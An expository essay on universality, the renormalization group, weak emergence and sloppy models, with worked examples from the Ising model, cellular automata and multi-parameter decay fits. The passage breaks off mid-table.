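# Universality, Renormalization and Sloppy Models: Can the Behaviour of Large Populations Be Predicted from a Few Parameters?

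## What would it mean to predict a population without simulating it?

Universality is the finding that systems with very different parts can obey the same quantitative laws on a large scale. Physicists found it in fluids and magnets near a particular kind of transition, and they explain it with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly replaces a detailed description with a coarser one. Work on "sloppy" models found that the outputs of a model with dozens of parameters often depend on only a few combinations of them. Both results suggest that researchers could sometimes predict what a large population will do without following each member. Researchers have since looked for such shortcuts in flocks, ecosystems, markets, electorates and, most recently, groups of AI agents. Whether they have found any depends partly on what counts as a prediction and what the shortcut is supposed to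 replace.

### Rules for the parts, outcomes for the whole

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a simple example of the difference between a rule for individuals and an outcome for a population. It runs in steps on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. This is the complete micro description. A macro outcome is a fact about the whole grid, such as whether the number of living cells grows for ever.

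Some macro outcomes are easy to work out. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. The glider, a pattern of five cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so anyone who has followed it for four steps on an empty grid can work out where it will be after four million. But the R pentomino, also a pattern of five cells, spreads irregularly, scattering debris and gliders, and nobody has found a way to learn whether it grows for ever except by running the rule. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

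The philosopher Mark Bedau defined weak emergence with cases like this one in mind (*Weak Emergence*, 1997). In a system with many parts, the microstates are the states of the parts, and the macrostates are properties of the whole that consist entirely of microstates, often averages over them. The microdynamic is the rule by which the microstates change. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters from outside and, if the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. A macrostate is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The work of predicting it then grows in proportion to how far ahead the prediction reaches.

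Bedau contrasts weak emergence, which involves nothing mysterious, with a "strong" kind, in which the whole would have causal powers that its parts do not supply. He finds the strong kind "uncomfortably like magic". Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps of a weakly emergent system, so weak emergence is not a matter of ignorance or slow computers. A theorem supports part of this for the Game of Life. Conway proved that suitable patterns can act as a universal computer, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the activity ever stabilises. The evidence about the R pentomino is weaker, because people have looked for a shortcut and not found one, which does not prove that none exists.

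Weak emergence, however, concerns a particular outcome from a particular start, and a forecaster may only want to know how often an outcome occurs. Bedau considers the property of producing a glider within a hundred steps. For most individual starting patterns, the only way to find out whether they have this property is to run the rule. But if one fills many grids at random and runs them all, the fraction that produce a glider settles near some number *k*, which is a law about random grids. Finding *k* takes simulation, but a person who knows it can say roughly how many of the next thousand random grids will produce gliders without running any of them. Bedau also notes that a step-by-step derivation can hide a simpler macro-level explanation that holds across systems with different micro rules.

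We therefore need to know when a few parameters can replace the simulation. Another of Bedau's examples shows how useful one parameter, the mutation rate, can be. In Norman Packard's computer model of evolution, simulated organisms inherit their strategies for finding food, with random mutations. When the mutation rate is well below about one in a thousand, the population stays stuck on one strategy. When it is well above one in a hundred, the gene pool becomes a constantly changing mixture of unrelated strategies. The fate of any single organism still depends on a long chain of accidents, but an observer can tell from the mutation rate which of the two kinds of population to expect. Physicists have developed this kind of knowledge most fully for a model with a much simpler rule.

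### The Ising model

Wilhelm Lenz proposed the Ising model in 1920, and Ernst Ising solved its one-dimensional version in his 1924 doctoral thesis (Berche, Henkel and Kenna, *Critical phenomena*, 2009). The model consists of units on a grid, each with the value +1 or −1. In a magnet, each unit represents an atom whose magnetic moment points up or down along one axis of the crystal. Neighbouring units tend to take the same value, and noise, which in a magnet is heat, works against this agreement.

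A simulation of the model picks a unit at random and adds up the values of its neighbours to get a total *S*. It sets the unit to +1 with probability e^(*JS*) / (e^(*JS*) + e^(−*JS*)), and otherwise to −1, then repeats the process with another unit. *J* is the strength of the pull between neighbours relative to the noise. If *J* is 0, both values are equally likely. On a cubic grid, each unit has six neighbours. If four of them are +1 and two are −1, *S* is 2, and the unit becomes +1 about 69% of the time with *J* = 0.2 and about 98% of the time with *J* = 1.

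The average of all the values, *m*, is the order parameter, which measures how ordered the whole population is. It is 0 when the two values are equally common and +1 or −1 when the units all agree. The strength *J* is a control parameter, a quantity whose change moves the system from one kind of collective behaviour to another. Temperature can also be the control parameter, since raising it lowers *J*. On a large cubic grid, *m* stays at 0 while *J* is small and begins to move away from 0, without a jump, at a definite value of *J* called the critical point.

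Two other quantities diverge at the critical point of an infinite grid. The correlation length is the distance over which the states of two units remain statistically related. Far from the critical point it spans a few cells, while at the critical point there are patches of agreement at every size. The susceptibility is how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push, such as a weak magnetic field that favours +1. One can also measure it from the size of the spontaneous fluctuations in *m*.

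Close to the critical point, all these quantities follow power laws. If *t* is the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature, the order parameter is proportional to *t* raised to some power, and the susceptibility and the correlation length are each proportional to 1/*t* raised to a power. These powers are called critical exponents. For example, if the order parameter's exponent is one half, reducing *t* to a quarter of its value halves the order parameter.

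### The mean-field equation

The simplest way to avoid simulating the model is to suppose that every unit responds to the average of the whole population instead of to its particular neighbours. Physicists call this a mean-field description. From the probability above, a unit whose neighbours add up to *S* has an average value of

(e^(*JS*) − e^(−*JS*)) / (e^(*JS*) + e^(−*JS*)),

which is the function tanh(*JS*). A unit with *z* neighbours, each at the population average *m*, has *S* = *zm*. Write *K* for the product *zJ*, the total pull on a unit relative to the noise. The average of the units must then equal the average that they respond to, so

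*m* = tanh(*Km*).

A population of any size now comes down to one equation with one parameter, *m* = tanh(*Km*). The value *m* = 0 always solves it, and whether there are other solutions depends on *K*. For every positive number *x*, tanh(*x*) is smaller than *x*. If *K* is 1 or less, tanh(*Km*) is therefore smaller than *m* for every positive *m*, so there is no positive solution. If *K* exceeds 1, tanh(*Km*) is close to *Km* for small *m*, and so larger than *m*. But tanh is always less than 1, so at *m* = 1 the right-hand side is smaller than the left. The two sides must be equal somewhere in between, and they are equal only once because the curve bends steadily downward. By the same argument, there is a matching solution with negative *m*.

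If chance makes +1 slightly more common among the units, the units that respond to this imbalance produce a new one about *K* times as large. The imbalance shrinks with each round when *K* is below 1, and when *K* is above 1 it grows until most units agree and few remain to switch.

With *K* = 1.5 and a slight initial majority, *m* = 0.10, substituting 0.10 into the right-hand side gives 0.149. Repeating the substitution gives 0.220, 0.318, 0.444 and 0.582, and the values level off at 0.859. An average of 0.859 means that about 93% of the units share one value and 7% hold the other. With *K* = 0.5, even a large initial majority of *m* = 0.8 falls to 0.380, 0.188 and 0.094 on its way to 0. When *K* is 1.5, the equation does not show which value the majority will hold, because −0.859 is also a solution and chance events early on determine which of the two the population reaches. Finding that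 out, or identifying the units in the 7%, would require going back to the simulation.

The equation also gives critical exponents. For small *x*, tanh(*x*) is close to *x* − *x*³/3, so *m* ≈ √(3(*K* − 1)) just above the threshold, and the order-parameter exponent is one half. The solution is about 0.17 at *K* = 1.01 and about 0.33 at *K* = 1.04, four times as far from the threshold. The susceptibility can be found by adding a small push *f* inside the function, so that *m* = tanh(*Km* + *f*). Below the threshold this gives *m* ≈ *f*/(1 − *K*), so the susceptibility exponent is 1. The population multiplies the push by 10 at *K* = 0.9 and by 100 at *K* = 0.99.

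The mean-field equation is exact for an infinite population in which every unit interacts equally and weakly with every other. It can fail badly when each unit has only a few neighbours. For a line of units, where each has two neighbours, the equation puts the threshold at *J* = 0.5, but Ising's solution of the one-dimensional model shows that the line never orders above zero temperature. The two-dimensional model does have a transition, and Lars Onsager calculated its specific heat exactly in 1944. No exact solution was available for three dimensions, so physicists turned to long series expansions and computer simulation.

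### Fluids and magnets

Physicists first found the critical point in fluids, well before anyone had a model of it. According to Berche and colleagues, Charles Cagniard de la Tour put a flint ball in a closed vessel partly full of liquid in 1822, rolled the vessel, and listened to the ball splash through the surface. Above a certain temperature the splashing stopped, because there was no longer a surface. He then heated alcohol in a sealed glass tube and saw the liquid swell to about twice its volume and vanish. When the tube cooled, a thick cloud appeared. Below the critical temperature, the tube holds a dense liquid and a thin vapour. The difference between their densities, which is the fluid's order parameter, shrinks as the temperature rises and reaches zero at the critical point.

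In the 1890s Pierre Curie noticed the resemblance to a magnet, whose magnetization vanishes in a similar way at a critical temperature. One can make the resemblance concrete by dividing space into cells and assigning +1 to a cell that contains a molecule and −1 to an empty one. Neighbouring cells tend to match because molecules attract each other. This is a crude description of a real fluid. Molecules move about and can be any distance apart, while the magnetic atoms of a crystal stay in place, and nothing in a fluid corresponds to the magnet's exact symmetry between up and down.

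Measurements nevertheless give the same exponents. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2002) collects results from dozens of experiments, including a 1984 measurement by Pestak and Chan on simple fluids at the liquid-vapour transition, which gave an order-parameter exponent of 0.327 ± 0.002. For magnets, *Experimental Characterization of the Ising Model in Disordered Antiferromagnets* (Belanger, 2000) lists an exponent of 0.325 ± 0.005 for iron fluoride (FeF₂). FeF₂ is a uniaxial antiferromagnet, which means that its moments point one way or the other along a single axis and neighbouring moments tend to point in opposite directions. The antiferromagnetism makes little difference, because the iron atoms form two interlocking sets, and if the sign of every moment in one set is reversed, neighbouring moments tend to agree. The order parameter is the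 average moment after that reversal.

| Critical exponent | Mean-field equation | Simple fluids | FeF₂ | Three-dimensional Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter | 0.5 | 0.327 ± 0.002 | 0.325 ± 0.005 | 0.3265 ± 0.0003 |
| Susceptibility | 1 | 1.233 ± 0.010 | 1.25 ± 0.02 | 1.2372 ± 0.0005 |
| Specific heat | 0 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.005 | 0.110 ± 0.001 |

The last column gives Pelissetto and Vicari's summary of the calculations. The fluid's exponent for specific heat, the heat needed to warm a material by one degree, comes from an experiment on sulphur hexafluoride aboard the Spacelab D2 mission, whose results appeared in 1999. The exponents agree with one another and with the Ising model, but they are far from the mean-field values. Johannes van der Waals's 1873 theory of fluids has mean-field exponents, and by 1896 Jules-Émile Verschaffelt had found that they did not fit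 real fluids.

The agreement is imperfect, since the same collection includes a 1995 liquid-vapour result of 0.341 ± 0.002 for the order parameter, which differs from the 1984 figure by several times the stated errors. Pelissetto and Vicari judge that the experiments substantially agree, with small discrepancies. Such experiments also have to get very close to the critical point. *Neutron scattering and the critical behavior of the three-dimensional Ising antiferromagnet FeF2* (1987) covered temperatures from 10% down to 0.01% away from it.

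Near the critical point, only a few properties are particular to each fluid. One is the critical temperature itself, which is 374°C for water. Physics Today (1977) printed data from helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water that fall on a single curve after rescaling with two constants for each fluid. One can therefore predict how the gap between liquid and vapour closes in a sixth fluid without simulating its molecules. This requires measuring the critical temperature and the size of the gap at one nearby temperature, and taking the exponent from the Ising model. Halving the distance to the critical temperature should then shrink the gap to about 80% of its size, whereas the mean-field equation would give 71%.

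## Why can different small-scale rules produce the same large-scale behaviour?

The mean-field equation cannot explain why water and iron fluoride have the same critical exponents, because it predicts the same incorrect exponents for every system. The explanation began with Leo Kadanoff, who proposed in 1966 that a block of units close to a critical point acts much like a single unit, with its own pull on neighbouring blocks. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a method of calculation, the renormalization group, for which he received the 1982 Nobel Prize in Physics.

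The method repeats one step. Physicists divide the units into small groups, such as two-by-two squares, and replace each group with a single unit, which can take the group's majority value or the value of one member. They then shrink the picture so that the new units are as far apart as the old ones were. Finally, they work out what parameters a model of the new units would need to reproduce the old model's statistics at this larger scale. The new parameters usually differ from the old ones, and repeating the step produces a sequence of parameters called a flow. Physicists can follow this flow instead of every unit.

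### A chain that never orders

One can carry out the step exactly for a line of units. Papers on renormalization write *K* for the pull between two neighbours relative to the noise. This is the same quantity as *J* in the simulation rule for the Ising model, whereas the mean-field equation uses the total pull, *zJ*. Each pair of neighbours multiplies the probability of a configuration by e^*K* if the two agree and by e^(−*K*) if they differ.

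Take three units in a row and consider how often the outer two agree, whatever the middle one does. If the outer units agree, the middle unit either matches both, with weight e^(2*K*), or neither, with weight e^(−2*K*). The two weights add up to 2 cosh 2*K*, where cosh *x* is the average of e^*x* and e^(−*x*). If the outer units differ, the middle unit always matches exactly one of them. Each of its two options has weight 1, and the total is 2. The outer units are therefore cosh 2*K* times as likely to agree as to differ. Two units that pulled on each other directly with strength *K*′ would be e^(2*K*′) times as likely to agree as to differ, so removing the middle unit leaves a direct pull of

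*K*′ = ½ ln cosh 2*K*.

Removing every second unit of the chain gives a chain of the same kind with half as many units. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) works through this calculation, which Michael Nauenberg introduced in 1975. If *K* starts at 1, the first three steps lower it to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11, and it then falls towards 0, where the units do not affect each other. Starting with a larger *K* only delays this. When *K* is large, each step subtracts about 0.35 from it, so a chain with *K* = 10 takes about thirty steps to become disordered. Its correlation length is about 240 million units, and on any much longer scale it is disordered.

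A fixed point is a value that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has only two, *K* = 0 and infinite *K*, and every finite *K* flows to 0. The flow does not change direction at any value of *K*, so there is no transition, in agreement with Ising's solution. Singh and Singh repeat the calculation for chains in which two strengths of pull alternate or follow a Fibonacci pattern. They find the same two fixed points, so these arrangements do not change the large-scale behaviour.

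### A grid that orders

On a square grid, removing units exactly creates direct pulls between more distant units and among four units at a time, so the new model is more complicated than the old one. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff avoided this problem with an approximation, which Ueda (2024), in *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations*, explains. Keep every second unit in both directions, ignore the unit at the centre of each new square, and double the strength of the remaining pulls to make up for the ones that went with it. Each pair of surviving neighbours then has one unit between them, as in the chain, but with pulls of 2*K* instead of *K*. The result is

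*K*′ = ½ ln cosh 4*K*.

This equation has a third fixed point, near 0.305, and the flow runs away from it on both sides.

| Steps taken | Chain, starting at 1 | Grid, starting at 0.29 | Grid, starting at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.290 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.264 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.239 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.201 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.146 | 0.546 |

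A grid that starts at 0.29 looks more disordered at each larger scale, and one that starts at 0.32 looks more ordered. A grid that starts exactly at the fixed point, 0.305, looks the same at every scale. Each step doubles the grid spacing, so it halves the correlation length measured in spacings. At a fixed point this halving must leave the correlation length unchanged, so the length is either zero or infinite. It is infinite at 0.305, so this fixed point marks the critical point.

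The flow near the fixed point also gives a critical exponent. Each step multiplies a small distance from the fixed point, 0.305, by about 1.68. A grid that starts ten times closer needs about 4.4 more steps to move equally far away, since 1.68 to the power 4.4 is about 10. Each step doubles the length scale, so this grid's correlation length is 2 to the power 4.4, or about 22, times as long. The critical exponent is therefore about 1.34, because 10 to the power 1.34 is also about 22.

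On the square grid, the exact critical value of *K* is 0.4407 and the exact correlation-length exponent is 1. The Migdal–Kadanoff approximation is closer to these than the mean-field equation, which gives 0.25 and 1/2, but its exponent is still about a third too high. This error is serious because it could lead someone to mistake a magnet for a percolating liquid. Percolation, a model of liquid spreading through randomly open sites, has an exponent of 4/3 in two dimensions. The error comes from the approximation, not from the renormalization method. *Another Monte Carlo Renormalization Group Algorithm* estimates the new coupling from simulations on grids between 8 and 32 units across. It finds growth factors between 1.95 and 2.02 per step, which give exponents between 0.99 and 1.03.

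Migdal and Kadanoff's two operations can also be done in the opposite order, first removing the intermediate units and then doubling the pulls. The lecture notes *Statistical Mechanics I* (2025) work out this version, in which the fixed point moves to about 0.61 but the growth factor is still 1.68 and the exponent still 1.34. The second version is the first with every *K* relabelled as 2*K*, and relabelling a parameter moves a fixed point without changing how fast the flow leaves it. Similarly, the exact critical value is 0.2747 on a triangular grid and 0.4407 on a square grid, but the exponents are identical.

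### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

A realistic model needs more parameters than *K* because it may include pulls between second neighbours, pulls among several units, or an outside push towards one value. Physicists picture the flow in a space with one dimension for each parameter, where a model is a point that moves with every step. Theodorus Niemeijer and Hans van Leeuwen kept three parameters in a calculation for the triangular grid and found a fixed point from which small deviations grow in only one direction.

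Near a fixed point, a parameter is relevant if a small deviation in it grows under repeated coarse-graining, and irrelevant if the deviation shrinks. The parameter that grows or shrinks is usually a combination of the original ones. The fixed point for the three-dimensional Ising model has two relevant parameters, the distance from the critical temperature and the external magnetic field. Ten doublings of scale multiply a tiny deviation in temperature by about 60,000 and a tiny field by about 30 million.

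The slowest-shrinking irrelevant deviation falls in inverse proportion to the scale raised to the power 0.83, which physicists call the correction exponent. Each doubling of the scale leaves 56% of it. After ten doublings, when each unit stands for a cube about a thousand original units on a side, the deviation is about 300 times smaller than at the start. All the other irrelevant deviations shrink faster. In terms of information, coarse-graining compresses a model's predictions along the irrelevant directions and leaves the relevant ones alone (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021, *Information geometry of multiparameter models*).

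Universality arises when systems with different microscopic rules flow to the same fixed point. Two such systems start at different points in parameter space, but they flow to the same fixed point if their relevant parameters are at their critical values and they otherwise differ only in irrelevant ones. The exponents depend on the growth factors at that fixed point, so both systems have the same exponents. The number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the interactions usually determine which fixed point a system reaches.

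Fluids can behave like magnets at large scales even though they lack the magnet's symmetry between up and down. Most of the asymmetry between liquid and vapour acts like a magnetic field applied to a magnet, and an experimenter can cancel it by adjusting the pressure. The remaining asymmetry is "irrelevant" in the technical sense, meaning that its effect fades at larger scales.

Irrelevant deviations fade slowly, which is also why experimenters have to get so close to the critical point. Coarse-graining can only proceed until the blocks are about as wide as the correlation length, because beyond that the system has left the neighbourhood of the fixed point. At 10% from the critical temperature of a three-dimensional Ising magnet, the correlation length is only a few atomic spacings, and the slowest-fading irrelevant deviation has shrunk by a factor of about 3. At 0.01%, the correlation length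 is a few hundred spacings, and the deviation has shrunk by a factor of more than 100. An exponent measured at 10% can therefore still depend considerably on the particular material.

Most populations are not near a critical point. The renormalization group applies to them too, though the result is less surprising. Below the critical value of *K*, the flow ends at *K* = 0, where large blocks are nearly independent. The total of many nearly independent blocks follows the bell curve almost regardless of what the units do, and only the curve's average and spread depend on the details. This kind of universality is why a random sample of voters gives a usable poll, and forecasters used it long before Kadanoff.

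### What universality supplies and what it withholds

Systems in the same universality class share whole curves, called scaling functions, as well as exponents. One example is the single curve on which the measurements for helium, xenon, carbon dioxide and water fall. Certain ratios are also universal, such as the ratio of the susceptibility a small distance above the critical temperature to the susceptibility the same distance below it. This ratio is 2 in the mean-field equation and about 4.8 for systems in the three-dimensional Ising class, whether they are fluids or magnets, although the susceptibilities themselves differ enormously from one material to another.

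The location of the critical point is not universal. It depends on all the parameters, including the irrelevant ones, which affect where the flow starts even though they don't affect the exponents. Galam (2026), in *Two stroke Pumping Technique for Many-Body Systems*, compares ways to calculate the critical value for the Ising model. In three dimensions, a good estimate (about 0.2217 for the cubic grid) still takes heavy computation. Galam and Mauger found a formula that closely fits the known values in every dimension, but Galam writes that nobody has derived it. If the threshold is this hard to calculate for the simplest model in the subject, a forecaster should not expect to learn from a population's universality class how much noise or coupling will tip it over.

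Overall amplitudes are not universal either, which is why predicting the behaviour of a sixth fluid required measuring the gap between its liquid and vapour at one temperature. The universality class also does not determine a system's particular history, such as whether a cooling magnet will end up mostly +1 or mostly −1, or which patches will form on the way. An engineer who has already measured a fluid's critical temperature can do a lot with an exponent, but a government that wants to know whether a bank run will happen mostly needs the location of the threshold and the particular history, which the class does not provide.

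### Coarse-graining systems that seem to need simulation

The renormalization group works so well for magnets partly because the noise averages out. It is less obvious that coarse-graining should help with deterministic rules like the Game of Life, where a single changed cell can alter everything that follows. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested this on the elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of two-state cells, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The eight possible neighbourhoods give 2⁸, or 256, rules, which Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Wolfram had conjectured that many of them are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding a distant state is much faster than running the rule.

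Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and looked for a way to translate each block into one coarse cell, and for a new rule that the coarse cells would follow. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for *N* steps and then translating had to give exactly the same row as translating first and running the new rule for one step. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right or 0 with 1.

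Rule 146, one of the successes, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so black stretches shrink steadily from both ends. We can therefore predict without a simulation that a solid black stretch of 30 cells in rule 146 will disappear after 15 steps. Changing one cell elsewhere in the row can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider region, but the prediction still holds if the change leaves the row of blocks the same.

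Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), includes a case closer to populations. Rule 184 is a toy model of a one-lane road, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise waits. Grouping the cells in pairs reduces it to a rule with three states, for empty, half-full and full stretches of road. This coarse version tracks the traffic jams but not the individual cars.

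Israeli and Goldenfeld also coarse-grained some systems that, like the Game of Life, can perform any computation, but the resulting rules predict less. Rule 110 reduces to rule 0, in which every cell becomes 0 after one step. The reduction works because rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010. If a coarse cell is 1 for that sequence and 0 for everything else, the coarse row is all 0s from the first step onwards. The coarse rule therefore correctly predicts only that 01010 will not appear. The reduction of Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's 14-state universal automaton is somewhat more informative. Albert and Culik left part of the rule table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld specified that cells stay the same in those cases. They could then reduce the automaton to a four-state rule under which nothing changes, and which tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the original.

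Israeli and Goldenfeld also suggest why coarse-graining succeeds so often. The rule for a large block has an enormous table, but a short program can generate that table from the original rule, so it has many regularities. With blocks of two cells, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to two-state automata, but for randomly chosen automata with equally large tables, they succeeded only about once in 16 million attempts. They conjecture that nearly every rule has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and part of it counts reductions to rule 0, which are uninformative because rule 0 sets every cell to 0.

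Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched all blocks of up to seven cells for reductions from one elementary rule to another. They found 56 new ones, more than half of which lead only to rule 0 and its counterpart rule 255. They still found none for the 16 rules that had not been reduced before, and they had no method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any scale.

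These results show that one macrostate of a system can be weakly emergent, in Bedau's sense, while another is not. Computing the exact row that rule 146 reaches after a million steps may well take a million steps of work, but computing the lifetime of a black stretch takes only a division by two. Even a proof that a system can perform any computation does not settle whether a particular coarse question about it is easy to answer.

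*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and argues that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables, using the ideal gas law as its example of simplicity at the right scale. The automata do not support a claim this strong. Nobody has found the right variables for rule 30, and those found for rule 110 predict something that hardly anyone would want to know. A coarse description is useful to a forecaster only if it keeps what the forecaster wants to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that the system determines which coarse descriptions are possible, and that the observer can choose only among those.

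### Does the renormalization group explain universality?

Physicists agree about the calculations, but philosophers disagree about which part of them explains the shared behaviour. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that the explanation is the demonstration, provided by the renormalization group, that the details in which a fluid differs from a model as crude as the Ising model are irrelevant to that behaviour. On their view, a list of the features that the fluid and the model have in common is not an explanation, because it leaves open why those features are enough and why the differences do not matter.

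Marc Lange replied in 2015 that a model helps explain its target only because it shares certain features with it, while leaving out the disturbing factors. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) quotes him as tracing a model's usefulness to "its representing accurately enough the target system". Alexander Reutlinger defended a similar position in 2017, under the name "commonality strategy". He asks how explaining critical exponents differs from explaining the ideal gas law. Hydrogen and nitrogen obey the same gas law because both consist of many molecules that barely interact, and nobody thinks that this explanation needs anything beyond the shared features.

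Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Lange and Reutlinger can reasonably explain why water and iron fluoride have the same exponents by citing features the two share, namely three dimensions, short-range interactions and an order parameter that is a single number with a sign. But nobody could have picked out these features by inspecting the two substances. Before the 1960s a physicist might equally have guessed that the shape of the molecules or the strength of the forces mattered. The renormalization flow shows which features matter, and Batterman and Rice are right that a list of shared features would not. The gas law seems different mainly because the features that matter are so few and so easy to guess.

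A related dispute is whether universality counts against reduction, the idea that the laws of the whole can be derived from the laws of the parts. Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, summarises Batterman's view as the claim that some macroscopic behaviour cannot be fully reduced to microscopic laws. Jeremy Butterfield disagrees in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), holding that emergence and reduction are compatible. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) describes universality as a case of multiple realizability, in which different underlying systems have the same higher-level property, and finds that this poses no problem for reduction. The worked examples favour this reading. The flow for the chain is derived from the microscopic rule by adding up weights, with no extra law at the larger scale. The flow also shows that many other microscopic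 rules would have led to the same large-scale behaviour.

The first dispute matters in practice for applying universality outside physics. If the shared features explain the common behaviour, a researcher might assign a flock or an electorate to a universality class by checking its dimension, its symmetry and the range of its interactions. Goldenfeld's *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) defends minimal models, arguing that a model in the right class gives quantitatively accurate results for the transition, and cites the onset of turbulence in certain fluid flows as a success. But the checklist for magnets came from calculating their renormalization flows. Birds and voters might differ from magnets in some other relevant feature, and a researcher who has no renormalization flow for them has to find that out from data.

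## Why do models with many parameters often depend on only a few combinations?

Without a renormalization flow for a model of a flock or an economy, a researcher can still find out which parameters matter by changing them slightly and measuring how much the predictions change. In many models from biology, physics and economics, several parameters can change a lot with almost no effect on the predictions, as long as they change together in the right proportions. Physicists call such models sloppy.

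### An example with two parameters

Suppose a sample contains two radioactive substances that decay at rates *a* and *b*, and an instrument measures the total amount left at time *t*:

*y*(*t*) = e^(−*at*) + e^(−*bt*).

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) uses sums like this as its standard example. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 1.2, and the instrument takes readings at times 1, 2 and 3, each with a random error of the same typical size. Without the errors, the readings would be 0.669, 0.226 and 0.077.

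The Fisher information matrix measures how easily data could distinguish one set of parameter values from another set close to it. It has a row and a column for each parameter. The entry for two parameters is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the product of the rates at which the logarithm of the outcome's probability changes with each parameter. If the errors follow a bell curve, this simplifies to the sum, over all readings, of the product of the rates at which the predicted reading changes with each parameter, divided by the square of the error's standard deviation.

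In the example, the two rates at time *t* are −*t*e^(−*at*) and −*t*e^(−*bt*). With the standard deviation as the unit, the matrix is:

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.231 | 0.172 |
| *b* | 0.172 | 0.130 |

If *a* changes by a small amount *p* and *b* by *q*, the squared changes in the three readings add up to about 0.231*p*² + 0.344*pq* + 0.130*q*². The eigenvectors of the matrix are the two perpendicular directions in which a step of a given length makes this sum largest and smallest. The eigenvalues are the sums for a step of length 1 in each of those directions. They are about 0.36 and 0.0013, a ratio of about 280.

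The direction with the large eigenvalue is stiff, meaning that the predictions are very sensitive to parameter changes along it. In this direction, *a* rises by 0.8 for every 0.6 that *b* rises. A step of length 0.1 takes *a* to 1.08 and *b* to 1.26, and lowers the first reading by 0.046. In the sloppy direction, *a* rises by 0.6 for every 0.8 that *b* falls. A step of the same length takes *a* to 1.06 and *b* to 1.12, and no reading changes by more than 0.004.

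The data therefore give a good estimate of 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*, which is roughly an average of the two rates. If each reading has an error of 0.01, the uncertainty in each combination is 0.01 divided by the square root of its eigenvalue, or 0.017 for the stiff combination and 0.28 for the sloppy one. The individual rates are poorly known, with uncertainties of 0.17 for *a* and 0.22 for *b*. The data are not even enough to show that the rates differ, because a model in which both substances decay at a rate of 1.09 gives almost the same three readings.

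### Seventeen models of living cells

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, applied this analysis to 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. They expressed changes in each parameter as changes in its logarithm, so that a step is a percentage change whatever the units, and calculated how much these changes would alter the molecules' concentrations over time.

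All 17 models were sloppy. In 16 of them the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the parameters had to move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest to change the model's behaviour by the same amount. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations. Most combinations involved many parameters.

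One of the models, by Kevin Brown and colleagues, describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Brown's group fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but it still precisely predicted how a protein called ERK would respond when a drug blocked part of the signalling network. The prediction was precise because it depended almost entirely on the stiff combinations of parameters, which the data had fixed.

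Measuring the parameters one by one would have been much less efficient. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that an equally precise prediction would require measuring all 24 of the parameters involved to within 25%. For about 18 of them, knowing that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range would make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25%. Such a model can therefore predict well with poorly known parameters, but only if it has been fitted to data on the system's collective behaviour.

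### Coarse observation makes a model sloppy

Machta, Chachra and colleagues compared sloppiness directly with renormalization in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), using two models whose large-scale behaviour physicists already understood.

In the first, particles start at one point on a line. At each step, a particle stays put or hops up to three places left or right. Seven parameters give the rates of these moves, and the data are the numbers of particles at each place after some number of steps. After one step, the number at each place depends on just one parameter, so all seven eigenvalues are equal and the model is not sloppy. After several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The stiffest direction changes the total number of particles, which can grow or shrink in this model. The next changes their average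 drift, and the third changes the diffusion constant, which sets how fast they spread out. The others change finer features of the distribution, such as its lopsidedness.

Machta and colleagues also derived a formula for how each eigenvalue changes when there are many steps and no drift. The table uses it to show the effect of waiting 100 times longer before observing.

| What the direction changes | Eigenvalue grows as | Effect of a 100 times longer wait |
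|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | steps^1.5 | 1,000 times larger |
| Drift | steps^0.5 | 10 times larger |
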